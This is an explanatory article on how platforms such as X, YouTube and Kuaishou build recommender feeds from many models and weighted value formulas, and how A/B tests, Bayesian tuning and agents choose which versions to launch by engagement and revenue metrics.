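# How A/B testing for engagement and revenue shapes recommender systems and their users

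## Recommender systems and how a feed is built from many models

A recommender system is software that chooses and orders the items each user of a website or app sees, such as videos on YouTube, posts on X, products in an online shop, and the adverts among them. A large platform has millions or billions of items but can fit only a handful on the screen, and it chooses them with a chain of machine-learning models and hand-written rules. Engagement is what users then do, such as clicking, watching, commenting, opening another session, or coming back the next day. The models learn from records of engagement, and companies judge the whole system largely by engagement and revenue.

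Each part of the chain has a narrow job. One model finds posts similar to those a user has liked before, another estimates the chance that the user will reply to a given post, and a rule deletes duplicates. Nobody designed any of these parts to change what people want. But engineers keep proposing changes to the chain, and companies decide which to keep by running A/B tests, live experiments that give randomly chosen users different versions of the system and compare the results. A new version can win a test by serving the tastes people already have. It might also win by changing people so that they want things that are easier to supply, or so that they get into the habit of checking back. Choosing versions by business results might therefore lead a system made of narrow parts to change its users.

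A component of a recommender system is a single model or rule with a narrow task, and the composite is the whole deployed system that the components form. Users interact only with the composite, and an A/B test measures how they behave when they do. An engineer could therefore know exactly what each component is trained to do and still not know how the composite affects people over a year. This problem is also relevant to the idea in AI safety that a collection of narrow AI services should be easier to keep safe than one general agent.

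### One request, step by step

The present design is about a decade old. *Deep Neural Networks for YouTube Recommendations* (Covington, Adams and Sargin, 2016) described two neural networks used in sequence. The first cut millions of videos down to hundreds, and the second ranked those by expected watch time. *Recommending What Video to Watch Next* (Zhao and colleagues, 2019) described a YouTube ranking model that predicted several things at once, including clicks, likes and dismissals. Engineers manually tuned the weights used to combine these predictions. Current systems have more stages, but they still retrieve items before ranking them, and many still combine separate predictions using weights.

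X is the easiest place to follow a request through, because the company publishes its code. It first did so in 2023, when it was still called Twitter. Messing called that release "highly redacted" and incomplete in *What Can We Learn From Twitter's Open Source Algorithm?* The 2026 releases contain much more. The notes to the May release describe each stage of the "For You" feed (X, 2026). On 13 August the company added the weights it uses in production, as Antipov (2026) reported for a Russian trade site in *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* ("Copying a link is worth 40 times a like").

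When a user opens the feed on X, a coordinating program fetches the user's recent history of likes, replies and other actions, along with the list of accounts the user follows. The retrieval stage uses this information to select a few thousand candidates from the available posts. It needs no model for posts from followed accounts, because a program called Thunder keeps recent posts in memory and returns the relevant ones. For posts from accounts the user doesn't follow, X uses a "two-tower" model. One network turns the user's features and history into a list of numbers, a second network does the same for every post, and the system returns the posts whose numbers give the largest dot product with the user's. Engineers generally train such models so that a user's numbers are close to those of posts the user went on to engage with. Retrieval only has to include good posts among the candidates,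 not put them in the right order. But a post it misses cannot reach the user, however highly the later stages would have scored it.

Filters then remove duplicates, old posts, posts the user has already seen, posts by blocked or muted authors, and posts containing muted words. These filters are rules and have no training target.

The next step, prediction, takes most of the computing. The user's history and the remaining candidates go into a transformer (the type of neural network behind chatbots) that X adapted from its Grok-1 language model. For each candidate, the transformer estimates the probability of each action the user might take. The May release notes list fifteen actions. Eleven are more or less welcome, such as a like, a reply, a repost, a click on the author's profile or a pause over the post. The other four are "not interested", mute, block and report. *A Like Is Worth 0.5*,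 an unsigned and AI-assisted reading of the August code, counts about sixty predictions, including some that are not probabilities, such as the number of seconds a user will spend looking. In each case, the model is trained on what the person did when shown the post.

X built the predictor so that a post gets the same score whatever else is in the batch. This lets the company store scored posts for three minutes and reuse them when the user refreshes, but it also means that the predictor never evaluates the feed as a whole. Every action on the May list is something a user does on seeing a single post or shortly after, so none of them measures how the user is doing a month later.

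### The value model

The value model is the formula that combines the sixty predicted actions, each with a weight, into one ranking score. X's version is a plain weighted sum.

score = Σᵢ wᵢ × P(actionᵢ)

Here P(actionᵢ) is the predicted probability that this user takes action *i* on this post, and wᵢ is the weight for that action. The formula combines the probabilities into a single number per post and has no training target of its own.

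Suppose a feed ranks two posts, X and Y, by likes and comments alone. Post X has a 0.10 chance of a like and a 0.02 chance of a comment, while post Y has a 0.06 chance of a like and a 0.05 chance of a comment. If both weights are 1, post X scores 0.10 + 0.02 = 0.12 and post Y scores 0.06 + 0.05 = 0.11, so post X ranks first. If the weight on comments rises to 5, post X scores 0.10 + 5 × 0.02 = 0.20 and post Y scores 0.06 + 5 × 0.05 = 0.31, so post Y ranks first. The person sees a different feed even though the models and their estimates haven't changed. The two posts tie when a comment weighs 4/3 as much as a like, and any higher weight puts post Y first.

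The main weights in X's August code, as Antipov lists them, put far more distance than that between likes and replies.

| Predicted action | Weight |
|---|---|
| Copying the post's link to share it | 20 |
| Reply, quote, or sending by direct message | 5 each |
| Following the author | 4 |
| Ordinary share | 2 |
| Repost | 1 |
| Like | 0.5 |
| Clicking through to the post | 0.4 |
| Opening an external link | 0.2 |
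| Opening a photo or video | 0.05 |
| Blocking the author | −31.2 |
| "Not interested" | −43.2 |
| Muting the author | −58.8 |
| Reporting the post | −234 |

The weights multiply the predicted probability that this particular viewer will take an action, not the number of other people who have taken it. X's developers added a note to the code explaining this the day after people saw these figures, divided 234 by 0.5 and wrongly concluded that one report cancels 468 likes. Reports are on average more than a thousand times rarer than likes, so without a huge weight they would never affect the score. If a viewer has a 0.10 chance of liking a post and a 0.0001 chance of reporting it, the possible like adds 0.05 to the score and the possible report subtracts about 0.023, a little less than half as much.

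Weights can also depend on the viewer's relationship to the author. According to *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, X raises the reply weight for original posts from 5 to 20 when the viewer and the author follow each other. This moves a post up a long way if it seems likely to draw a reply, but has little effect if it seems unlikely to.

Platforms set the weights separately from training the predictors. Training affects how well a model estimates the chance of a reply, but it doesn't determine whether a reply should count for 5 or for 20. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter Showed Us Its Algorithm. What Does It Tell Us?* pointed out that platforms tweak these formulas often, and that the weights published in the 2023 release had already changed once by the time of writing. The 2026 releases allow a closer look. In *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, a user's AI-assisted reading of the early December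 code, Mick traced the weight on "not interested" from −43.2 in August to −47.52 in late September, −52.272 in mid-October, −53.07 in early November and −55.72 in December. The first two changes each increased the weight's magnitude by exactly ten per cent, which suggests that a person or a tuning program changed a setting, since a coefficient fitted to data would be unlikely to change by such a round percentage twice in a row.

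Mick's summary is that "not interested" now lowers a post's score more, which is true relative to direct-message shares but not to likes. Only the ratios between weights affect the order of posts, because multiplying every weight by the same number leaves the order unchanged. Since August, the weight on a like has risen from 0.5 to 0.708, so the penalty for "not interested" has fallen slightly relative to a like, from 86.4 times its weight to 78.7 times. The weight on a direct-message share is still 5, and the penalty has risen from 8.6 times that weight to 11.1 times. Over four months, the company has changed what its feed favours without needing to change a predictor.

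YouTube currently weighs one action against another before training its ranking model, whereas X does so afterwards, so the worked example doesn't carry over unchanged. *Self-Evolving Recommendation System* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes the model that orders videos on YouTube's watch page. The model estimates the long-term value of showing a given user videos in a given order. Engineers train it against a reward, a formula that turns what users did during a session into a number. The formula can use about a hundred signals and combinations of signals, including watch time, survey answers and measures of whether people return. Because the weighing is built into the label the model learns to predict, changing the formula means retraining the model, which changes its outputs. The model also accounts for longer-term effects than X's predictor does, because its target is cumulative.

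The reward formula is nonetheless set outside training, as X's weights are. Wang and colleagues list it as part of the system's configuration, along with the network design and training procedure. They call the reward a proxy and warn that a model can get better at maximizing a poorly defined reward "to the detriment of user satisfaction".

### After the score

The weighted sum ranks the posts, and several more components then rearrange them to produce the finished feed. Most of these components are rules with settings that someone chose.

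X first adjusts the scores of posts whose negative predictions outweigh the positive ones, compressing them into a narrow band just above zero so that these posts rank below all others. Next, one post may be raised to around fifteenth or sixteenth place if its author has fewer than 1,000 followers and the post has fewer than 1,000 views. Antipov notes that some settings of this boost vary between experimental groups, which is a sign of A/B tests in the published code.

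X then lowers the scores of additional posts by the same author. An author's first post keeps its full score, the second keeps 62.5 per cent, the third 43.75 per cent, and so on towards a floor of 25 per cent. (The multiplier for a post with *k* earlier ones by the same author is 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.5ᵏ.) Posts from accounts the user doesn't follow keep 75 per cent of their score. According to the code examined in *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, so do replies and reposts from accounts the user follows.

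The last step before selection adds variety. A method called a determinantal point process picks a set of posts that score well and don't resemble each other too closely. One setting, currently 0.65, controls the balance between score and variety.

Fifty posts remain, and the user will see thirty-five of them. The extra fifteen allow for removals by policy checks, which run after ranking. These checks use a post's safety labels to decide whether to show it, put it behind a warning or drop it. Some of the labels come from classifiers trained to predict whether a post is spam or breaks a rule. The checks are stricter for posts from accounts the user doesn't follow, so an author's followers can see a post that is missing from everyone else's feed.

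Policy labels can also change a post's score. Mick found that by December X had begun looking up labels for posts that fish for replies, and X says that predicted replies to such a post no longer count towards its rank. One switch for this is not in the public code, so Mick is inferring that it is turned on. If it is, one classifier's output removes the reply term from the value model for those posts, while the model that predicts replies stays the same.

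Adverts go in at the end. X's blending program separates posts that are safe to show beside adverts from those that are not, then rearranges ordinary posts so that each advert appears next to suitable ones. Advertisers' preferences therefore affect the order of posts unrelated to them.

A simple component late in the process can affect how users respond to a feed. In an experiment, the image-sharing platform Pinterest removed the diversity step from its home feed while the predictors kept the same task. *Short-term vs long-term engagement*, on sysdesign-wiki, quotes the company's engineers on the results. Users saved more items on the first day, but the effect on saves had turned negative by the second week, and time spent had fallen by more than 2 per cent after the first week. The account is second-hand, and users probably got tired of seeing similar things rather than undergoing a lasting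 change in what they want. Still, it is a clear example of users responding over two weeks to a property of the whole feed that scoring each item on its own would miss.

### How far one model is replacing the chain

Engineers are trying to get rid of separate components, but X's August code still has several around its predictor: the author markdown, the discount for strangers, the variety step, two sets of visibility rules and the advert blender. X wrote in its May notes that it had eliminated "every single hand-engineered feature and most heuristics" and relied on its transformer instead. That may well be true within the predictor itself.

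*OneRec* (Deng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes how Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video company with hundreds of millions of daily users, replaced retrieval and ranking with a single generative model. It reports a 1.6 per cent rise in watch time. The longer *OneRec Technical Report* (OneRec Team, June 2025) lists three complaints about the old chain. More than half of the resources used in serving went on communication and storage rather than computation. The chain's structure made it hard to adopt methods that had worked for language models, such as reinforcement learning. And the company applied hundreds of competing goals, for users, creators and the platform, at different stages, which made the whole system less consistent.

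OneRec generates recommendations much as a language model generates text. Engineers first group videos into clusters, using both their content and the behaviour of the people who watch them. They then cluster the differences between each video and the centre of its group, and repeat this step once, so that three cluster numbers, from coarse to fine, represent each video. An encoder reads the user's history, and a decoder produces the numbers of the next videos to show, one after another. In training, the model first learns to predict which video comes next, and reinforcement learning then pushes it towards videos that score well under a separate reward system.

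By mid-2025 OneRec was handling about a quarter of requests in Kuaishou's main app and its Lite version. Time spent rose by 0.54 per cent in the main app and 1.24 per cent in Lite, and running costs were about a tenth of those of the old pipeline. Most of the gain in time spent came from adding a reward model that picks among the videos the generator proposes. The generator alone raised time spent by only 0.01 per cent in the main app and 0.06 per cent in Lite. Matching a mature pipeline with one network is a considerable feat of engineering, but the version that beat the pipeline used a second model to choose from the first one's output, which is a new form of retrieval and ranking.

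Later systems follow the same pattern. *OneMall* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes Kuaishou's generative recommender for e-commerce, which serves more than 400 million people a day. Its ranking model supplies the reward used to train its retrieval model. In *Gryphon-v2* (2026), a generator proposes candidates and a ranking module sets the final order, although the paper's full title describes one model replacing a cascade. The ranking module shares part of its network with the generator and was trained using a larger ranking model that is not used in serving.

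At the end of 2026, recommender systems can still be described as composites, although the description fits some better than others. It fits X well, and Wang and colleagues call YouTube's recommender system "an ensemble of algorithms and models". Kuaishou's system has fewer parts and joins them more tightly, but the generator, the reward model and the scheme that numbers the videos are still distinct.

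The bigger change is in the main component's purpose. In X's design, the predictors only estimate, and the company applies its priorities afterwards through the weights. In a generative system, the company applies them through the reward, and training pushes the generator towards whatever the reward favours. *Gryphon-v2* notes that some systems use learned reward models or hand-made functions, while OneRec's second version takes its rewards directly from users' feedback. A reward of that kind brings the component's own objective close to the engagement figures the company uses to judge the whole system, so it is harder to argue that no part of the system has engagement as its objective. The definition of the reward, like the weights on X, still comes from outside the training, as does the decision about which trained version to release.

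## How an A/B test decides which version is kept

Companies usually decide which version to release by running an A/B test. Suppose a short-video platform ranks videos by adding ten times the predicted chance that the user will finish the video to the predicted time the user will spend on it. An engineer proposes cutting the ten to nine. Short videos are easier to finish and long ones take up more time, so the new version would show people more long videos. Nobody can tell from the formula whether people will then watch more overall, and engineers are poor at guessing. Kohavi, Tang and Xu (2020) report in *Introduction and Motivation*, the opening chapter of their handbook on A/B tests, that only a third of the ideas Microsoft tested improved the metric they aimed at, and that the rate was about 10 to 20 per cent at Google and at Bing, Microsoft's search engine.

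### Splitting the users

The platform runs each user's ID through a hashing function to get an effectively random number, which decides the user's arm of the test. The same ID always produces the same number, so each person stays in one arm throughout. *Online Controlled Experiments and A/B Tests* (Kohavi and Longbotham, 2023) gives two reasons for splitting by user rather than by page view: people get a consistent experience, and the company can measure things like sessions per user. Both arms run at the same time, so a holiday or a big news story affects them equally. Engineers usually start the new version on a small share of users in case it is badly broken, then raise the share. For a given number of users, arms of equal size give the most precise result.

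Without random assignment, a company could hardly tell whether the new version caused a difference between the groups. For example, people who see more error messages in Microsoft's Office 365 are less likely to cancel their subscriptions, but only because heavy users see more errors and also cancel less often. A company that compared people who had chosen a new feature with people who hadn't could similarly credit the feature with a difference that came from how heavily each group used the product.

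Engineers check the split with an A/A test, in which both groups get the same version. About 5 per cent of these tests should show a "significant" difference by chance, and a much higher rate suggests a fault in the assignment or the records. *SID-Coord* (2026), which describes a change to search on a short-video platform, reports a seven-day A/A test followed by a seven-day A/B test.

Kohavi and Longbotham recommend running a test for at least one full week, because people behave differently at weekends, and for longer if the first reaction to a change may not last. Published tests of recommender systems often stop after a week or two. However, Kohavi, Deng and colleagues (2012), in *Trustworthy Online Controlled Experiments*, found that running a test for longer did not narrow the range of uncertainty for several of Bing's main metrics, including sessions per user. *Setting the duration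 of online A/B experiments* (2024) gives a formula in which the number of users and the length of the test affect precision separately.

### Choosing what counts as better

A bug in one Bing test gave some users very poor search results. Queries per user rose by more than 10 per cent and revenue per user by more than 30 per cent. People searched again because the first results were poor, and they clicked on more adverts because the adverts were more useful by comparison. The version with the bug therefore did better on both measures Bing's executives used to judge progress, its share of searches and its revenue.

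Kohavi and colleagues dealt with this by splitting monthly queries into three factors: the number of users, sessions per user, and queries per session. The design of a test fixes the number of users, and queries per session can rise because people are struggling. They therefore made sessions per user a key part of Bing's criterion, reasoning that satisfied people come back more often. That inference is sensible for a search engine, where people arrive with a task, but weaker for a feed that people may open out of habit.

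The measure used to decide an A/B test is called the overall evaluation criterion. It is something a company can measure within a week or two and believes will drive its long-term goals. It can combine several metrics. Bing's, for example, combines revenue with sessions per user and other signs of a good experience. Kohavi, Tang and Xu list "fitness function", a term from evolutionary computing, as a synonym.

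A north star metric, such as long-term retention or revenue, is often closer to what the business wants but harder to change. *Pareto optimal proxy metrics* (2023) notes that many tests don't clearly show whether an idea has improved the north star metric. Companies therefore also use proxy metrics, which respond sooner or more visibly. YouTube has a hierarchy of north star metrics, and Wang and colleagues compare launches on both a YouTube-wide metric and one for the part of the site that changed.

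A proxy can fail even when it correlates strongly with the north star. *Evaluating Decision Rules Across Many Weak Experiments*, by researchers at Netflix and Cornell (Chou, Gray and colleagues, 2025), gives the example of clickbait. It might make everyone click more without keeping them subscribed, even if highly engaged users are the ones who stay. The test of a proxy is whether past changes that raised it also raised the north star. *Blending Proxy Metrics with a North Star* (Chou, 2026) proposes using both metrics, with more weight on the north star in large tests and more on the proxy when it has a good record.

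Guardrail metrics limit what a company will give up for a gain. *Risk-aware product decisions in A/B tests with multiple metrics* (Schultzberg, Ankargren and Frånberg, 2024), a paper from Spotify, describes a test that aims to raise minutes of music played, with podcast minutes as the guardrail in case the music displaces podcasts. The new version passes the guardrail only if the data rule out a fall in podcast minutes larger than a set margin. Finding no significant fall isn't enough, because a small test would rarely detect a real one. To recommend a launch, Spotify requires a gain on at least one success metric and a pass on every guardrail. It also checks all these metrics for falls and the test itself for faults, such as groups of the wrong relative size.

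Guardrails protect only what somebody has thought to measure, and companies disagree about which metrics to use as guardrails. *Deep Cross-Division Network for Product-and-Ratio Feature Interactions in Industrial Ranking* (2026) lists total view time first among its gains, at 0.33 per cent over two weeks. *Hierarchical Exponential-Gaussian Mixtures for Watch-Time Distribution Prediction* (2026) treats the same metric as a guardrail.

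### From an estimate to a decision

When the test ends, analysts subtract the old version's average from the new version's and express the difference as a percentage. They add a 95 per cent confidence interval, calculated by a method that would capture the true effect in 95 out of 100 repeated tests. *SID-Coord* raised search watch time by 0.369 per cent, with an interval from 0.05 to 0.69. The interval excludes zero, so the result is statistically significant, and the company could be fairly confident that the change had helped. It would still have little idea how much, because the largest effect in the range is about fourteen times the smallest.

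In many companies, people make the final decision at a launch review. Other companies use a decision rule, a fixed procedure for choosing an arm based on the results. The simplest rule is to launch the arm with the best result on the north star metric. Stricter rules require a significant gain in that metric, or a significant gain in a proxy with no breach of a guardrail.

Rules still leave room for judgement. *AgentX* (2026) describes a system that runs such tests automatically and whose verdicts are keep, extend and discard. A person reviews any change that breaches a guardrail, and a change with a large enough benefit can go ahead despite moderate harm to a guardrail. When Bing added extra links to adverts, revenue rose but measures of user experience worsened. The team kept the links but showed fewer adverts per query to compensate, and still gained tens of millions of dollars a year.

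Companies can also test the rules they use to decide which versions to launch. Chou and colleagues applied different rules to 123 past Netflix tests, most of which tried to raise engagement through changes such as better recommendations. They estimated that a new rule would have increased the total gain in the north star metric by 33 per cent. The p-values were between 0.07 and 0.09, above the usual 0.05 threshold, but Netflix reasonably adopted the rule because the potential gain was large and the cost modest.

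### Why tiny differences matter

Large platforms care about effects too small for users to notice. *HGenPush* (2026) reports that the first version of a recommender for push notifications raised time in the app by 0.095 per cent and the complete version by 0.148 per cent, and describes the gains as having "substantial business value". If 400 million people each spent an hour a day on an app, a 0.06 per cent rise would add about two seconds per person and 240,000 hours in total each day.

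Detecting such a small effect takes an enormous number of users. Kohavi, Deng and Vermeer (2022), in *A/B Testing Intuition Busters*, give a standard formula for the number needed in each arm:

n = 16σ² / δ²

Here σ² is the variance of the metric between users and δ is the smallest difference the company wants to detect. The difference between the two averages has a standard error of σ√(2/n). An estimate must be at least 1.96 standard errors from zero to count as significant. For 80 per cent of tests to reach that threshold, the true difference must be another 0.84 standard errors higher, or 2.8 in all. Setting δ equal to 2.8 standard errors and solving for n gives 15.7σ²/δ², which rounds up to 16σ²/δ².

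If the standard deviation of watch time equals its average, a company needs 40,000 users in each arm to detect a 2 per cent change and about 44 million to detect a 0.06 per cent change. *PROMISE* (2026) describes a week-long test at Kuaishou of a new search method inside its generative recommender, with about 20 million users per arm. On the same assumption, a test of that size could reliably detect effects of about 0.09 per cent. The company reported a gain of 0.131 per cent in total time on Kuaishou Lite. A site with 100,000 users in total could not reliably detect effects smaller than about 1.8 per cent.

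Analysts can also reduce the variance with CUPED, a common method that uses each person's behaviour before the test to adjust for existing differences between users. Halving the variance halves the number of users needed.

### How gains add up, and why they fall short

Small gains matter because companies make many changes. If a platform launched 200 changes, each raising watch time by 0.06 per cent, the total gain would be 1.0006²⁰⁰ − 1, or about 12.7 per cent. Bing's search relevance team, several hundred people, had to raise one overall metric by 2 per cent a year. The company calculated the yearly gain by adding up the effects of every change the team launched.

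The 12.7 per cent figure is right only if every effect is real, lasts, and doesn't depend on the others. The first condition fails because some versions win by chance. At Bing's success rate of 15 per cent, 150 of 1,000 ideas would be real improvements. If each test had an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real gain, 120 of those would show a significant gain. About 21 of the other 850 would show one by chance, so 21 of the 141 winners, or 15 per cent, would have no real effect. Kohavi and colleagues put the share at 22 per cent for companies such as Netflix, where about one idea in ten succeeds. If the tests had only a 20 per cent chance of detecting a real gain, more than half of Netflix's winners would have no real effect. These figures are rough because the success rates come from companies' own published estimates, some of them old.

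Real improvements that pass a test also look better than they are, an effect known as the winner's curse. Suppose a change truly adds 0.06 per cent, and the standard error is 0.04 per cent (which, on the earlier assumption about watch time, means 12.5 million users in each arm). Only estimates above 0.078 per cent count as significant, so this change can pass only if its effect is overestimated. The average estimate among passing tests would be about 0.104 per cent. After 200 such launches, the company would have recorded a gain of about 23 per cent, when the real gain was 12.7 per cent.

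Chou and colleagues found this bias in the Netflix tests. They consistently overestimated the total gain when they used the same data to pick winners and measure their effects. They corrected for this by picking each winner using some of the users and measuring its effect on the rest. Running more tests doesn't remove the bias, because it depends on the size of each test. To avoid the bias, Bing tested the finished change again and credited the team only with the second result.

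The most striking replications come from outside recommender systems. In *Trustworthy A/B Patterns and the Winner's Curse*, Kohavi, Linowski and colleagues (2026) ran eight tests of popular website changes, such as rounded buttons, with a median of 2.4 million users per test. All eight effects were much smaller than earlier reports had claimed. Two were significant in the expected direction, and one was significant in the opposite direction. The earlier claims probably came from tests far smaller than Kuaishou's, so results at a large platform are unlikely to be as exaggerated. But even with millions of users, the team couldn't measure effects on revenue or purchase rates in a practical amount of time, so it relied on proxies such as clicks.

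The effects of different changes can also overlap. If two changes each raise watch time by moving the same long videos up the feed, launching both may add little more than launching one. Chou and colleagues assume that effects are independent, which they consider reasonable for Netflix's many modest changes to different parts of the product. They acknowledge that this assumption can fail when tests try redundant changes. The assumption seems riskier for a team that keeps adjusting a single ranking formula.

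Finally, some effects fade as people get used to a change. The first week's result can be too high if people click on a new feature because it is new, or too low if they are still learning to use it. For instance, Pinterest's removal of its diversity step would have won a one-day test judged on saves.

### When both arms train the same model

The statistics so far assume that putting one user in an arm has no effect on users in the other. This assumption often fails on social networks, where people in different arms talk to each other. Recommender systems have another problem, because data from both arms usually goes into the same training set.

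Si (2024), in *Tackling Interference Induced by Data Training Loops in A/B Tests*, analyses almost exactly the change proposed at the start of this section. Users who get the new formula watch more long videos, and their behaviour goes into the data used to retrain the two predictors, which serve both arms. Predictions therefore shift for users of the old formula too, and some of them see different videos. The new formula, in turn, relies on predictors trained partly on the old formula's users. Neither arm behaves as it would if everyone had that arm's version.

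Si simulated this with 1.28 million users, each with 100 candidate videos, half short and half long. Si knew the true effect of lowering the weight on finishing from ten to nine, because Si could also run the simulated platform entirely on one version or the other. The table shows watch time per video over 100 repeated tests, with arms of equal size, under four ways of training the predictors. The last column comes from A/A tests, where the false alarm rate should be 5 per cent.

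| Training during the test | Average error in the estimated effect | Spread between repeated tests | False alarms in A/A tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both arms' data pooled | −0.059 | 0.009 | 7% |
| No retraining | −0.047 | 0.008 | 6% |
| Separate data for each arm | 0.008 | 0.042 | 65% |
| Pooled data, weighted to resemble each arm's own | −0.005 | 0.012 | 9% |

With pooled data, the bias was about seven times the standard error of 0.008 that an analyst would have reported from the usual calculation. It understated the extra time people spent with the new formula. Training each arm on its own data removed most of the bias but made the results far noisier than the standard error implied. Si's weighted method does best here, although its false alarm rate was 45 per cent for another metric, the share of short videos.

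These results all come from simulation. Si also built a flaw into the predictors, which treat short and long videos as more alike than they are and are therefore sensitive to the mix of videos in their training data. The mechanism should exist wherever arms share a model that keeps learning, but a real platform can't use these numbers to estimate the size of its own bias.

### The advantage of the established version

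A new version is also tested on a platform that the old one has shaped. In *Algorithm Adaptation Bias in Recommendation System Online Experiments*, Zheng and Zhao (2025), who work at the games platform Roblox, define the resulting error as the effect measured in a test minus the effect of switching everyone to the new version and letting the platform settle. They argue that this error is usually negative when the new version has a small share of users, so tests tend to underrate new versions.

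A small test can miss effects that a full launch would have. One reason is that both versions train on shared data, most of which comes from users of the old version. If the new formula favours longer videos but reaches only 5 per cent of users, few creators will start making them, so the test can't include the better long videos that might follow a full launch. Some items also need a large audience before they take off, and multiplayer games need enough people in the same test group to play together.

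Their evidence is two sets of cases. In the first, Roblox launched a new thumbnail format in two phases to different groups of users. Tests before each phase showed no significant effect, but analyses after launch showed a gain both times. The authors suggest that creators had redesigned their thumbnails to suit the format, or that games favoured by the new design had become more popular and were then recommended more. In the second set, changes to ranking goals and training settings produced small gains in tests and consistently larger ones after launch.

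These cases fit the theory but are weak evidence for it. Zheng and Zhao give no effect sizes and don't explain what they compared the platform with once everyone had the new version. A seasonal rise or another launch could have contributed. They also chose the cases as examples, so these can't show how common the problem is. The winner's curse has the opposite effect, making launched changes look better in tests than they turn out to be. For any single launch, a company may not know which error is larger.

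Zheng and Zhao suggest raising the new version's share to half of all users and checking whether its measured effect grows, then tracking which items gain exposure after launch. If they are right about the direction of the bias, a change that suits the current content and models has an advantage in the test over one that would work well only after creators and models had adjusted. Selection by A/B test would then favour changes that continue the platform's current direction.

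### Which version won, but not why

Correcting all these errors would give a company a better estimate of how much the new version changed a metric, but it wouldn't explain how. As Kohavi (2016) said in a talk, controlled experiments "tell you which variant won, not why".

*Hierarchical Exponential-Gaussian Mixtures*, for example, reports a test of a watch-time model in which skips within three seconds fell by 6.23 per cent and videos per session rose from 28.52 to 31.16, while total view time and likes barely changed. The paper attributes the gains to fewer immediate skips and more meaningful viewing. That is plausible, but the model could also have favoured videos with catchier openings, which keep more people watching past three seconds. Watches of ten seconds or more rose by 5.75 per cent, which is some evidence against that explanation, but watching for ten seconds does not show that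 someone was glad to have watched.

Similarly, a 0.06 per cent gain in watch time from the formula that favours longer videos would look the same in the results whether it came from people who already preferred longer videos or from people who came to prefer them during the test. Companies often calculate hundreds of other metrics, which can rule out some explanations, but a typical decision rule doesn't require an explanation before launch. Bing's engineers knew not to launch the version that raised revenue by 30 per cent because they had found the bug and could see that the search results were bad. They would have had no bug to find if revenue had risen because of a gradual change in what people wanted.

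## Where new versions come from: engineers, automatic tuners and AI agents

An A/B test can only compare versions that already exist. For years engineers wrote nearly all versions by hand. In the late 2010s Facebook and LinkedIn began letting programs choose some of the numbers in their ranking formulas. In 2026 YouTube, Meta, Kuaishou and NetEase described agents (programs in which a language model plans steps and uses software tools) that do much of the engineers' work.

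### Engineers and their separate parts

*AutoLR* (Zhang, Chen and Xiao, 2026) describes how changes usually launch at DASHEN, a gaming-community app owned by the Chinese company NetEase. An engineer finds a promising idea in a research paper or an old experiment, adapts it to the production code, trains the changed model and checks its predictions against recorded data. If this offline check goes well, the idea gets a live test and then a launch review. *AgentX* reports that the cycle at Kuaishou often takes weeks, and that engineers spend much of that time pulling data, editing configurations and maintaining pipelines.

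The work is divided in much the same way as the system. *Online parameter selection for web-based ranking problems* (Agarwal et al., 2018) describes a LinkedIn feed that mixed the output of separate services for connections' updates, job recommendations, adverts and news. Each service supplied its own candidate items and predictions, and each type of content usually had its own business metric. Kuaishou also has separate core metrics and guardrails for e-commerce, live streaming, advertising and ordinary viewing. One team can raise its own metric by taking screen space from another. With the work divided this way, a new version to be tested is normally the existing system with one part changed, and the existing system has built up from earlier changes that passed their tests.

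*CORAL* (Azhar, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Meta, criticizes manual tuning as slow and reactive. It says that each experiment explores a small area, and that engineers tend to act only when they notice a problem or an opportunity. Settings that nobody revisits become outdated as content and users change. The paper also says that new users suffer most, because they barely affect the averages that guide decisions. Although the paper is promoting its own replacement for manual tuning, its criticism is plausible.

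### Tuning the weights automatically

Weights were a natural place to start automating because they are only numbers. Trying three values for each of 13 weights in a value model would mean testing 3¹³, or about 1.6 million, combinations, and one live test can take a week or more. Facebook's engineers typically adjusted settings one at a time, which can miss values that work well only together.

Letham, Karrer and colleagues (2018), in *Efficient tuning of online systems using Bayesian optimization*, explained how Facebook searched with far fewer tests:

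1. Engineers choose which settings may vary and by how much, which metric to raise, and which other metrics must stay within limits.
2. They run live tests of a few configurations scattered across the allowed range.
3. A program fits a statistical model called a Gaussian process to the results. The model assumes that similar settings give similar results, and it predicts the metric for every untested configuration, along with the uncertainty of each prediction.
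4. The program picks the configurations most worth testing, engineers test them live, and the program refits the model. The cycle repeats until the search ends.

The program chooses what to test by calculating each configuration's expected improvement, which is the average of max(0, f(x) − f(x*)), where f(x) is the unknown result for configuration x and f(x*) is the best result so far. Suppose the best configuration so far raised a metric by 0.10 per cent. The model predicts 0.12 per cent for configuration A, with a standard deviation of 0.02, and 0.08 per cent for configuration B, with a standard deviation of 0.10. The expected improvement is about 0.022 percentage points for A and 0.031 for B. The program therefore ranks B higher, because B could do much better than the current best, although it will probably do worse.

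Live results are noisy, so f(x*) is uncertain too. *Constrained Bayesian Optimization with Noisy Experiments* (2017) extended the calculation to account for this and for uncertainty about whether a configuration stays within the limits. Facebook used the method to tune six settings of an indexer, the component that decided which content reached a ranking model, and found a significantly better configuration. It tested the settings live because, according to the paper, a model's performance also depends on the many connected systems that feed it.

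Facebook then applied the approach to the value model of its News Feed. Letham and Bakshy (2019), in *Bayesian Optimization for Policy Search via Online-Offline Experimentation*, tuned between 10 and 20 settings at once, using 40 to 50 live tests per search. To run fewer live tests, they used a simple simulator that replayed recorded sessions under new weights and added up the predicted user actions. The simulator tended to exaggerate effects, probably because people have limited time and attention, but its results correlated with live ones, and the statistical model could learn to correct them. In one search over 13 settings, most of the initial configurations broke a limit, and none of the rest beat the weights engineers had set by hand. Two more rounds found configurations that were clearly better.

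People still set the objective. In Letham and Bakshy's example, a team wants to maximize "a measure of meaningful interactions" while limiting the effect on other kinds of engagement.

LinkedIn went further and merged testing with launching. Its program maximized the share of sessions in which a member liked, commented on or shared something, while allowing the other metrics to fall by no more than 1 per cent. Every hour it updated the probability that each set of weights was the best. A set with a 60 per cent chance of being best would go to roughly 60 per cent of members, with some random exploration. Agarwal and colleagues reported that the weights the program found in 36 hours balanced the metrics better than the best weights engineers had found in seven days.

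By 2020 LinkedIn was also using the same machinery for adverts, notifications and suggested contacts. *Rise of the Machines: Removing the Human-in-the-loop*, a talk by Gupta and Ouyang (2020), explained the version for notifications. The app sent a notification when a weighted sum of the predicted chances of a click and a visit passed a threshold. The program looked for the threshold that produced the most sessions while keeping to a minimum number of clicks and a maximum number of notifications.

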